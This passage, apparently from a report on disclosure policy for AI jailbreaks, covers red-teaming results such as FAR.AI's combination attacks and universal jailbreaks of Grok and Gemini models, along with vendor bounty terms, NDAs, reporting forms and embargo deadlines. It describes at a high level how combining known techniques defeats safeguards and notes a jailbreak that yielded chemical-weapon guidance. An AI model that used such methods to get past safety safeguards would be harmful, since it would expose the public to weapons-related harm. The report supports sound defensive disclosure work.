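The experiment also suggests how much a list of components helps an attacker. FAR.AI had an experienced red-teamer choose the techniques for another 500 attacks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of these were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. Knowing what to combine helps, even if it saves little money on models this cheap to break. The red-teamer's attacks included no universal jailbreaks for the two strongest models. If a researcher did break one of those models, even a list of the components could be valuable to attackers, because neither random selection nor the red-teamer had found a combination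 that worked.

The overall cost of jailbreaking a model can hide differences between types of harm. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a prompt that gets past a model's biology safeguards may be worth withholding even when the model is otherwise cheap to break. But the search may have overlooked some biology jailbreaks, because FAR.AI's automated judge missed a third of the successful ones in a check against human ratings. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak did get detailed biological answers from Gemini and Grok models.

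FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more to run but can be particularly effective against well-defended models. AISI's attack is one of these, so the details AISI withheld could be much more useful to an attacker than another combination of familiar techniques.

### When someone else finds the same flaw

Coordinated disclosure assumes that nobody else is likely to find a flaw before the vendor fixes it. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held software flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw during a 90-day embargo would be only about 1.4%.

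AI has probably made this estimate too low. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, security expert Himanshu Anand no longer accepts that a person who finds a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it. Lbath and colleagues found that public vulnerability records from the first ten months of 2026 credited 2.6 times as many finders as a year earlier, and that 70% of the credits went to people who had never received one before. More people searching with similar tools should produce more duplicate discoveries, although these figures do not count duplicates directly.

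In 2026, maintainers who receive vulnerability reports argued on oss-security, a mailing list about flaws in open-source software, about whether to keep flaws found with AI under embargo. In April Jeremy Stanley, whose projects faced a flood of reports from people using AI, was tempted to assume that any such flaw is "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop using embargoes for them. Dahlman (2026), replying in the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wanted to distinguish flaws found with a small model on a Mac Mini from those that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. Dahlman also thought that dropping embargoes would interrupt maintainers more often and slow their work on fixes.

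In May Alan Coopersmith wrote that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers seemed to agree with Stanley. ROI AI (2026), posting from a sales address, said that making the reports public was careless because it would put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. It accepted maintainers working on a fix in public if they left out the sensitive details, which in effect splits the write-up.

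Jacob Bachmeyer replied that keeping a secret takes effort and can delay the patch. If an attacker can find the flaw with the same tool, the maintainers may be hiding a flaw that the attacker is already using. Bachmeyer suggested that duplicate reports could be a signal to end an embargo and fix the flaw faster.

Neither ROI AI nor Bachmeyer had much data. ROI AI had sent about a dozen reports to one project and had not heard that any were duplicates. Bachmeyer pointed out that many maintainers had probably stopped answering invalid reports. Bachmeyer also suspected that ROI AI was an AI system promoting a product, so its experience may not count for much.

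Stanley's presumption is a reason to shorten the embargo on a software flaw, but a weaker reason to publish an exploit. Even if many people could find the flaw, a ready-made exploit would save them work and reach others who would never have looked for one.

An attacker doesn't have to rediscover the specific jailbreak that a paper withholds. FAR.AI's random and expert-guided searches found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and almost any of them would work for an attacker. A rediscovery rate like the one for software would therefore overstate how much protection comes from withholding a jailbreak.

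Dahlman's distinction is useful for jailbreaks too, and researchers can apply it by recording how much work their own search took. If the search took only hours, as Barton-Cooper's did, or someone else has found a similar prompt, researchers can reasonably assume that attackers can find an equivalent, and warn vendors and users accordingly. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work on a well-defended model is more likely to stay secret if the researcher withholds it.

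## Who receives the held details, and what do they do with them?

A researcher who keeps an attack's prompts private has to give them to someone who can fix the flaw. Gleave and Barton-Cooper argued in August 2026 that there is often nobody suitable. They wrote that many vendors have no official way to report a jailbreak, and that those that do usually demand an NDA with no end date. Both have worked as red-teamers and would benefit from better terms, but the vendors' pages confirm most of their complaints about OpenAI and Anthropic. Their account is least accurate about Anthropic, which has more ways to report than they describe.

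### What the five largest American developers accept

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting safety problems. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of prompt injection that takes over a user's agent if the attack works at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

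Universal jailbreaks for biology go to a separate, private program. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this temporary program ongoing and doubled the reward to $50,000. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted sign an NDA. The April terms, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, put all prompts, model responses, findings and communications under the NDA, and "findings" would include the general part of a write-up.

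Anthropic has a similar program, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants get the questions and free access to a copy of its latest model for authorized testing. They may tell people that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

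Researchers outside these programs can report some weapons-related jailbreaks to Anthropic. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats, and mentions neither an application nor an NDA. Anthropic offers no reward there and does not say when researchers can expect an answer or whether they may publish. Still, the form makes Gleave and Barton-Cooper's claim that outside researchers have nowhere to safely disclose a weapons-related jailbreak to developers too strong in Anthropic's case.

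Anthropic also takes jailbreak reports by email, although it excludes jailbreaks from its policies on ordinary security flaws. It gives one address in the policy on its website, last updated in February 2025, and another in its May 2026 policy on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties. Longpre and colleagues found this kind of duplication at several developers.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability program and relies on the feedback tools in its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried these tools. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but Google does not acknowledge the report. A user can also fill in a form about unlawful content, but Google warns there that it may take no action. Neither tool lets the user describe a method that works on many requests.

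Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs too, according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper. SpaceXAI asks people to email reports about its models.

| Channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | NDA | Publication and reports to other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal ones, for $50,000 | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | None, apart from case-by-case exceptions | Not stated | Not stated |
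| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal ones, for up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, public form | Universal ones for biology, unpaid | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Anthropic, cyber program | Cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, unpaid | No | Publication once the timing is agreed; other vendors at any time |
| Google, product feedback | Single responses only | None mentioned | Not stated |
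| Meta | None | – | – |
| SpaceXAI, email | Any model issue | None mentioned | Not stated |

Both companies mention only biology in describing their bounties, although Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe the bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that produced good answers about chemical weapons but poor ones about biology would probably earn nothing from either company.

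Gleave and Barton-Cooper also ask for programs that run all year instead of for a month or two. Anthropic's program was already running continuously in March, and OpenAI's began to do so a few weeks before the Gleave and Barton-Cooper article appeared.

### Biology and hacking at Anthropic

Anthropic treats jailbreaks that help with hacking much more openly than biology jailbreaks, which can earn researchers $35,000 but which they may never be able to discuss. When it restored access to Fable 5, Anthropic announced a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in that model. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. The program pays nothing, but researchers can eventually publish their findings.

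They think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. The US government had reportedly forced the suspension of Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, so Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled such reports well. The timing fits this explanation, but biology also gives Anthropic better reasons for secrecy. An exploit loses much of its value once people patch the software it attacks, whereas a recipe for a pathogen is still dangerous after the model stops providing it. This justifies keeping the answers secret, and perhaps the test questions, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't reveal, a year later, that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

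Anthropic's policies also conflict when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. In its policy for security flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to every affected company and promises never to restrict such reports. The published terms of the biology bounty contain no exception for these reports, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper consider it legally unclear whether a participant may warn a second vendor. A researcher who wants to warn every affected company would be wise to do so before signing, though they might lose the reward.

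Even under Anthropic's more permissive rules, researchers have little freedom to publish the general part early. Anthropic's HackerOne policy supports their right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for Anthropic to do so. By contrast, when Anthropic reports serious flaws in other people's software, it normally aims to publish the details within about a month.

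### Why so many vendors turn jailbreaks away

Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh examined the public policies of 264 AI vendors for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took the vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, then searched company websites and bounty platforms for any instructions for outsiders on reporting a flaw. They found 168 such documents, some with only a contact address. About 40% of the vendors paid for reports, and another 16% had a formal program without rewards.

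Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues sorted the relevant passages by type of flaw and by whether the vendor accepted reports of it. As a check, two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and mostly agreed. The table gives some of the counts.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
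| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and most of the 264 vendors had no stated position on jailbreaks, but the pattern is fairly clear. Vendors welcome reports of attacks that hurt their customers or steal their property, and a jailbreak often does neither. Piao and colleagues found a similar gap in public reports of harm from AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content.

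The study covers policies up to August 2025, before OpenAI's public safety bounty and Anthropic's cyber program. It also leaves out private programs, which the companies most interested in jailbreaks tend to use for them.

One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks, quoted by Piao and colleagues, is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That makes little sense when the user wants help with a weapon, because the victims are outside the session, though it is reasonable when the user has tricked a chatbot into swearing.

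Google also argues that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible and that progress requires long-term work across several disciplines. OpenAI has similarly argued that problems with a model's behavior are a poor fit for bug bounties because nobody can fix them directly. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides could be right, since blocking one class leaves others, but the developer still needs someone to supply the examples.

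Google's argument is stronger against paying for jailbreaks than against accepting reports of them. At Anthropic's top rate, buying all 448 of the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 would have cost $15.7 million, though some were near-duplicates, and the model would presumably still have had others. A vendor can avoid this cost by paying only for jailbreaks of its best-defended models, or by reading reports without paying for them. OpenAI also weakens its own argument by offering $50,000 for the kind of flaw it has called unsuitable for a bounty.

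That is still much less than OpenAI pays for the worst conventional software bugs. It raised those rewards in November, and an exceptional report can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A skilled researcher who works for the money therefore has good reason to look for those bugs instead.

Vendors also have a practical reason to be wary of open channels. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, on October 1 Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in its open-source software until the end of the year, because it was receiving large numbers of automated reports and the vast majority were invalid. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that duplicate reports in another program have risen to 15 times their 2023 level. A public inbox for jailbreaks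 would probably draw many invalid and duplicate reports too. But a vendor can test a claimed universal jailbreak on a fixed set of questions, which should make false claims easier to reject, although someone still has to judge the answers.

Google has become more open about ordinary software flaws. It will normally publish a report automatically if the researcher submits it on or after December 1, 2026, and earns at least $10,000 for it, though no sooner than 30 days after the fix. Researchers can edit out sensitive material first or remain anonymous. Because Google excludes jailbreaks, the public won't learn about repaired safeguards this way.

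### What happens to a report

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, at the address the company gives for model issues, and received only an automated reply. The email included screenshots of several very harmful answers. One screenshot, which Barton-Cooper had redacted, showed step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction.

Having a well-known organization behind a report helps less than one might expect. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and Gleave knows people at others. He and Barton-Cooper write that the labs listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide on their own when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act. The two have needed personal contacts to get findings to the right team. The UK's AISI had a better experience when it reported a new class of attack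 to two companies, and both reproduced it.

Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which Boucher and colleagues told the makers of several commercial language systems about a text-encoding attack. Boucher's team received little response, and most of the makers did not introduce a fix at the time.

These are the reporters' own accounts, and there are too few to estimate how often vendors respond. SpaceXAI may have used Barton-Cooper's report without replying. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether keeping the details private gives the vendor time to fix the problem or only leaves users uninformed.

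Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that some vendors stay silent to avoid liability. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer who documents its models' risks may be creating evidence for a later negligence suit. A company might hope to avoid creating that evidence by never acknowledging a jailbreak report. Gleave and Barton-Cooper have no direct evidence that this happened at SpaceXAI, and understaffing would also explain the silence. Ignoring a report also gives a company little legal protection if the researcher has a dated copy of the email.

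When a vendor engages with a report, it can use the withheld prompts to train the classifiers that screen requests. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary security flaws within three business days and keep the researcher informed, but it makes no such promise on its jailbreak form.

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty agree that Anthropic may use, store, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely, for safety research and related purposes. Participants need permission to publish the jailbreak themselves.

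When a researcher reports a flaw to one AI developer, other developers may never hear about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, exchange such information. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the Forum to disclose how much members use the agreement. Until it does, researchers cannot assume that a flaw they report to one member will be shared with the others.

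### The dispute over NDAs

Anthropic says only that its NDA is meant to keep the program confidential, but there are better reasons for one. A participant who posted a working jailbreak before the fix could cause serious harm, as Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept. Participants also learn the test questions and may learn details of the safeguards, and either would help an attacker. An old jailbreak may work again on a new model, so it can make sense to keep the prompts private even after a fix.

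But these reasons all concern operational detail. An NDA that covers every finding also stops a participant from telling a regulator or a customer even that a model's biology safeguards failed in March and that the vendor repaired them in May. Gleave and Barton-Cooper conclude that the agreements protect the labs' reputations more than the public. They would narrow the NDAs and always allow participants to notify governments and other affected vendors.

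NDAs have also spread in ordinary bug bounties, where security researchers have criticized them. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when payment is uncertain. A participant whose report earns nothing may still have to keep quiet about it. Many commenters on the discussion site Hacker News made this complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 program. One who found the work appealing thought the NDA was "a lot to ask".

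A few comments aren't enough to tell how many capable people avoid bounties because of the NDAs. If many do, the NDAs could defeat one purpose of a bounty. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Someone with better motives who refuses the NDA is more likely to post it on social media, where attackers can read it before the vendor has acted.

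It is reasonable for vendors to check who someone is before giving them harmful biology questions and a model to attack. But vendors could still let that person describe the results in general terms later.

### Legal risk and safe harbor

Testing whether a model will help build a weapon usually means breaking the vendor's usage policy. Vendors' terms also commonly forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and Longpre and Appel warn that interpreting these terms broadly can deter people from looking for flaws. The vendor could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

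Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor for security research in 67% of the vendor policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of those that do not. However, a vendor that excludes jailbreaks from its policy may also exclude them from this protection.

In its policy for security flaws, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, but it excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. A few lines later, it invites people to email it jailbreaks. Anthropic may well intend to protect the people who do, but a cautious lawyer could not be sure. Anthropic also reserves the sole right to decide whether someone acted in good faith. People who join its biology bounty get explicit authorization to test, so in effect they accept the NDA partly in exchange for legal safety.

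The promise also doesn't cover account closures, which are more likely than lawsuits and can end a research project just as effectively. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that safe harbors cover both, provided that researchers disclose responsibly, do not misuse sensitive information and obey the law. If a dispute arose, researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could promise most of this on their websites without waiting for legislation.

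Longpre and Appel propose making it harder for developers to withdraw protection. A developer would promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken the developer's published testing rules. Anthropic's wording gives researchers less certainty because the company can refuse protection on its own judgment.

No vendor can fully protect a researcher when the evidence itself is illegal. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, the researcher may commit a crime by keeping the image or attaching it to a report. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warned people about this risk.

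### Sending one report to everyone

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models may have to fill in four different forms, or find four addresses, and explain the same attack each time. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers repeatedly asked them where to send such flaws, and the answer was often several places. The forms they surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or whether the researcher had used a website, a programming interface or another company's product, which developers said they also needed to know. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked whether the researcher had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first.

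In 2025, Longpre and Appel described a standard report that would identify the system, explain the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violated. The central body they wanted would also alert companies that build on the affected model and handle vendors' requests for more time.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to design FLARE-AI, which came out in July 2026. They also had security researchers try early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. The first questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the person to the proper authorities and does not take the report. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions appear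 next. Only six fields are required.

The researcher can download the finished report and send it privately, or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI does not store reports, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. Once the researcher names an affected model, the system suggests recipients, which can include public incident databases as well as vendors. Sending a report to a public database is useful for the general part of a finding but risky for a working jailbreak. A researcher who wants to split the write-up should make two reports and send the one with the prompts only to companies that can fix the flaw.

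FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send, but vendors can still leave them unread. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. SpaceXAI already had an address for model issues when Barton-Cooper wrote to the company, so a better form alone might not have changed the result.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper therefore want an independent clearinghouse. It would check each researcher's identity, confirm that the jailbreak worked and grade it by a standard rule, with outside specialists judging the model's answers. It would then notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterward, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from money contributed by the labs, and release figures on how long each company took to fix its flaws.

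Such an organization could have helped Barton-Cooper. SpaceXAI would have found it harder to ignore a confirmed report that its competitors had also received, and Barton-Cooper would not have had to decide alone how much to publish. The published repair times would also let customers compare vendors without seeing any prompts.

The proposal has some drawbacks that FLARE-AI avoids. A clearinghouse that tests jailbreaks and hosts shared training data for the labs would hold a large collection of working attacks, so a break-in could be disastrous. Identity checks would exclude people who will report only anonymously, an option that Longpre and Appel want developers to offer. If the labs pay for the bounties, they may gain influence over the grades. Selling access to the full prompts, as Mozilla's 0DIN does, would be another source of money, but it would give more people access to the attacks.

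CERT/CC already does part of this work. In 2025 it contacted vendors about the two systemic jailbreaks, including some vendors that exclude jailbreaks from their own programs. It could not make the vendors respond, but it published its notice anyway, which a researcher bound by one vendor's NDA could not have done.

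## How long are details held, and what if there is no fix?

Most researchers who hold back an attack's details give the vendor a deadline. Without one, a vendor can keep a flaw secret by never fixing it, as some did under CERT's early policy.

### The 90-day custom

Software security researchers usually hold details back for 90 days. This practice comes mainly from Project Zero, a team Google formed in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software. Google (2010) had compared coordinated disclosure with full disclosure and saw no consensus on which was safer for users. Its researchers had long let vendors choose the publication date, but Google Project Zero (2019) later wrote that many fixes had taken more than six months and some flaws had never been fixed. Project Zero therefore gave every vendor 90 days, then published the technical details even if there was no fix.

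The number was a judgment about what would be ambitious but achievable, and others chose different ones. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, normally allowed 120 days, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022).

Project Zero has changed its rule several times. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors whose patch was almost ready (iTnews, *Google's Project Zero firms up 90-day disclosure policy*). In 2021 it began waiting 30 days after a fix before publishing, to give users time to install the patch.

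By July 2025, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without an available patch. Since the grace period began, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the following two weeks. That cluster of late fixes suggests that vendors were working to the deadline, but there is no comparison group to show how fast they would have been without one. The 2020 rule change, which held details for the full 90 days by default, seems to have mattered less. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google to Delay Publishing Vulnerability Details for 30 Days* reports that Project Zero saw no significant change afterward in how fast vendors developed patches.

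On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped the grace period and the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that AI has made rediscovery more likely and patches easier to turn into attacks, and that Project Zero now finds too many flaws to have time to negotiate over each one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) describes a similar cut, while OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no fixed deadline by default.

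Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws and could draw their staff away from more severe flaws reported by others. Some vendors might stop trying to meet the deadline. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

### Announcing a flaw before explaining it

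In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw about a week after reporting it. The announcement names the vendor and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. All technical details stay private until the deadline. The trial is aimed at products that contain other companies' components (Willis, 2025). A chipmaker may fix its driver months before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers, and with early notice the phone makers know to ask for it.

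Google Project Zero publishes less at this stage than most jailbreak researchers do in the general part of a write-up, since it doesn't reveal even the type of flaw. A single notice is of little use to an attacker, but many notices about the same code can suggest that it is a good place to search. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 open reports, 30 of which concerned the code that handles images in Apple's products.

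In Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Schneier liked the pressure the trial put on vendors but thought that notices without any indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when its competitors' products look unsafe. But the tracker has made Google's own products look unsafe too. Of the six flaws listed as past their deadline and unfixed, five were in Google's Android and Pixel products, and two of those had been open since March 17. So a public deadline doesn't always produce a fix, even when the researchers work for the vendor.

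A similar notice for a jailbreak might say that a vendor received a report of a universal jailbreak on May 4 and that a fuller account will appear on August 2. Customers would learn little from the notice, but the vendor could not later deny receiving the report.

### Deadlines at AI security firms

HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* sets a 60-day period, as Transluce's does. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, counts from the day it discovers or learns of the flaw, so any time it spends preparing the report leaves the vendor with less than 60 days. But outsiders who find a flaw in HiddenLayer's own systems must give it at least 90 days' notice before telling anyone else.

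Mindgard, another AI security firm, states a 90-day deadline in one passage of its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* but says in another that it will publish 30 days after its first report, so a cautious vendor would plan for 30.

| Organization | Normal deadline | Extension | If the vendor doesn't respond | If attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | Rare, for hardware | No separate rule | 7 days |
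| Zero Day Initiative (2022) | 120 days | Not stated | May publish 15 business days after first attempt | Not stated |
| HiddenLayer | 60 days | 30 days, for example if a patch is close | 45 days | Sooner, with no set period |
| Mindgard | 30 or 90 days | Usually up to 30 days, renewable | Moves toward publication after at least 30 days of attempts | May issue defensive advice before day 30 |

The account Mindgard publishes at the deadline includes guidance on reproducing the flaw. For a jailbreak, that would mean releasing the operational detail at the same time as the general part, although the reasons for releasing them are different.

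### Why a limited embargo can beat both extremes

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled the choice of a disclosure deadline. *The Oracle's Gambit* starts from a similar model, in which a coordinator sets the embargo and the vendor then picks its patch date. A fast repair costs the vendor more than a slow one. Users lose money until there is a patch, and lose it faster once the details are public. The vendor bears only part of those losses, for example through lost sales, so it tends to patch later than would be best for everyone. A deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor, so it patches sooner.

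As an invented example, suppose a flaw costs users $10,000 a day while only a few attackers know about it, and $90,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses. It also pays for the repair, which costs $32.4 million divided by the number of days it takes, so a 60-day repair costs $540,000 and a 180-day repair costs $180,000.

The vendor will keep delaying a fix as long as another day saves it more than it loses. While the flaw is secret, a day's delay costs $1,000, and the daily savings fall to that amount on day 180. Once the flaw is public, a day's delay costs $9,000, and the savings fall to that amount on day 60.

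| When the details become public | When the vendor patches | Users' losses | Repair cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Day 60 | $5.40 million | $0.54 million | $5.94 million |
| After 30 days | Day 60 | $3.00 million | $0.54 million | $3.54 million |
| After 60 days | Day 60 | $0.60 million | $0.54 million | $1.14 million |
| After 90 days | Day 90 | $0.90 million | $0.36 million | $1.26 million |
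| Never | Day 180 | $1.80 million | $0.18 million | $1.98 million |

Immediate publication makes the vendor hurry, but users face 60 days of attacks by anyone who reads the details. If researchers never publish the details, fewer people attack, but they have 180 days to do it. The 60-day deadline is best because it is the shortest one that the vendor will choose to meet. A 30-day deadline produces the patch no sooner and adds a month of public exposure. If AI cut the cost of repairs to a quarter, however, the vendor would meet a 30-day deadline, and 30 days would become the best choice in the table. The organizations now moving to 30 days are counting on a similar drop in repair costs.

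The result changes for a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, because most of the victims would not be the vendor's customers. A vendor that bore only a hundredth of the losses would take about 190 days to fix even a public flaw. Publishing everything on day 90 would then leave 100 days of public exposure and bring the total to about $10 million, compared with less than $6 million if the details stayed secret. Threatening to release the prompts is therefore a poor way to pressure such a vendor. Publishing the general part could work better, because the bad publicity would hurt the vendor and attackers would get much less help.

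Arora, Telang and Xu also considered users who can protect themselves before a patch arrives, perhaps by turning off a feature. Their ability to do so is a reason to shorten the embargo, though users who can't may end up worse off. The researchers found that giving a vendor more time does not always lead to a better patch.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied flaws recorded by CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others. These were software flaws that a patch could remove, so the figure probably overstates how much publication would speed up a fix for a jailbreak that a vendor doesn't know how to stop.

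### Two attacks that researchers held

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported an attack that made ChatGPT reveal text it had memorized in training. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than ten thousand examples. They discovered the flaw on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30 and allowed 90 days before publishing in late November. They also shared their findings with the makers of the other models they had studied.

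OpenAI's 90 days began 50 days after the discovery. Before then, in early August, several other researchers independently found the underlying exploit, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. They did not realize that the model was repeating its training data, which Nasr and colleagues had also missed at first. So from August, the embargo mostly withheld the explanation of why the exploit mattered.

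Nasr and colleagues wanted to warn developers against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. They could have given that warning in September by publishing only the general part. Publishing the method as well let other researchers check a surprising claim about a product whose training data was secret.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that outsiders could recover some of a commercial model's internal numbers by querying it. They extracted one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They informed the affected companies first and published in March 2024, after OpenAI and Google had changed their services to make the attack harder. The paper describes the method, its cost and possible defenses, and gives the two models' hidden dimensions (a basic measure of model size)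 as 1,024 and 2,048.

Carlini and colleagues also measured the hidden dimension of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo but left the number out at OpenAI's request. It would have interested OpenAI's competitors more than criminals, so withholding it mainly protected a trade secret. That same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published their own estimate in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). A researcher who publishes a method can keep one of its results private only if the vendor has already stopped others from repeating the measurement.

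### Partial fixes

Project Zero often had trouble deciding whether a flaw counted as fixed, and sometimes exchanged several messages with a vendor before they agreed. Its new policy avoids this argument by setting a publication date that doesn't depend on whether the flaw is fixed, though Project Zero will still say whether it is. For a jailbreak, the same policy could mean publishing a prompt that still works.

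Project Zero has argued that publishing an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers in the short term, because its reports usually describe only one of the flaws an attack needs, and an attacker would have to supply the rest. That argument does not apply to a complete jailbreak prompt, which an attacker can copy and paste.

Mindgard has disclosure rules written for AI. It accepts filters and other measures as fixes but judges them by how hard they are to get around, so a filter that misses a slightly reworded prompt may not count. If the vendor has to retrain its model, Mindgard will consider extending the deadline, provided the vendor protects users in the meantime.

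The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors less time when an earlier patch has failed. They get 30 days for a critical flaw that attackers are likely to exploit, 60 for a serious one that the old patch partly blocks, and 90 for less severe ones. Jailbreak researchers could also shorten their deadlines when a variant of a reported attack gets past the vendor's new filter.

Even when there is no fix, a deadline can push a vendor to add a temporary defense. It also gives the researcher a date for publishing how often the attack succeeded before and after the change. The researcher can keep the prompts private after that date if they still work.

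### Models that nobody can recall

Setting a disclosure deadline cannot get a fix into copies of a model that people have already downloaded. HiddenLayer's closest rule to this case is to wait 45 days before publishing flaws in obsolete software that has no active maintainer. More generally, if a fix is unlikely in time, HiddenLayer expects the maintainer to post an advisory with possible mitigations, and it may then share details to help others defend themselves.

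For a downloadable model, the advisory is the useful part of this. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter, and the company can test its next release against the attack. A short embargo gives the company time to prepare both. A longer one may be reasonable in cases like Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. Project Zero held the details for 216 days because hardware is much harder to fix than ordinary software. But extra time helps only if somebody is using it to build a defense.

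Once the advice is ready, researchers have little reason to delay the general part. The end of the 90-day embargo doesn't justify releasing the prompts, because the old copies will still be just as vulnerable.

### Vendors that don't answer

Barton-Cooper reported a flaw to SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. HiddenLayer treats a vendor as unresponsive if it doesn't acknowledge a report within 15 days, so under HiddenLayer's rule the flaw would have become public by mid-December. Neither HiddenLayer nor Mindgard says whether an automated reply counts as an acknowledgment. Researchers who set deadlines should state in advance whether it does, because otherwise a vendor could gain weeks from an automated reply.

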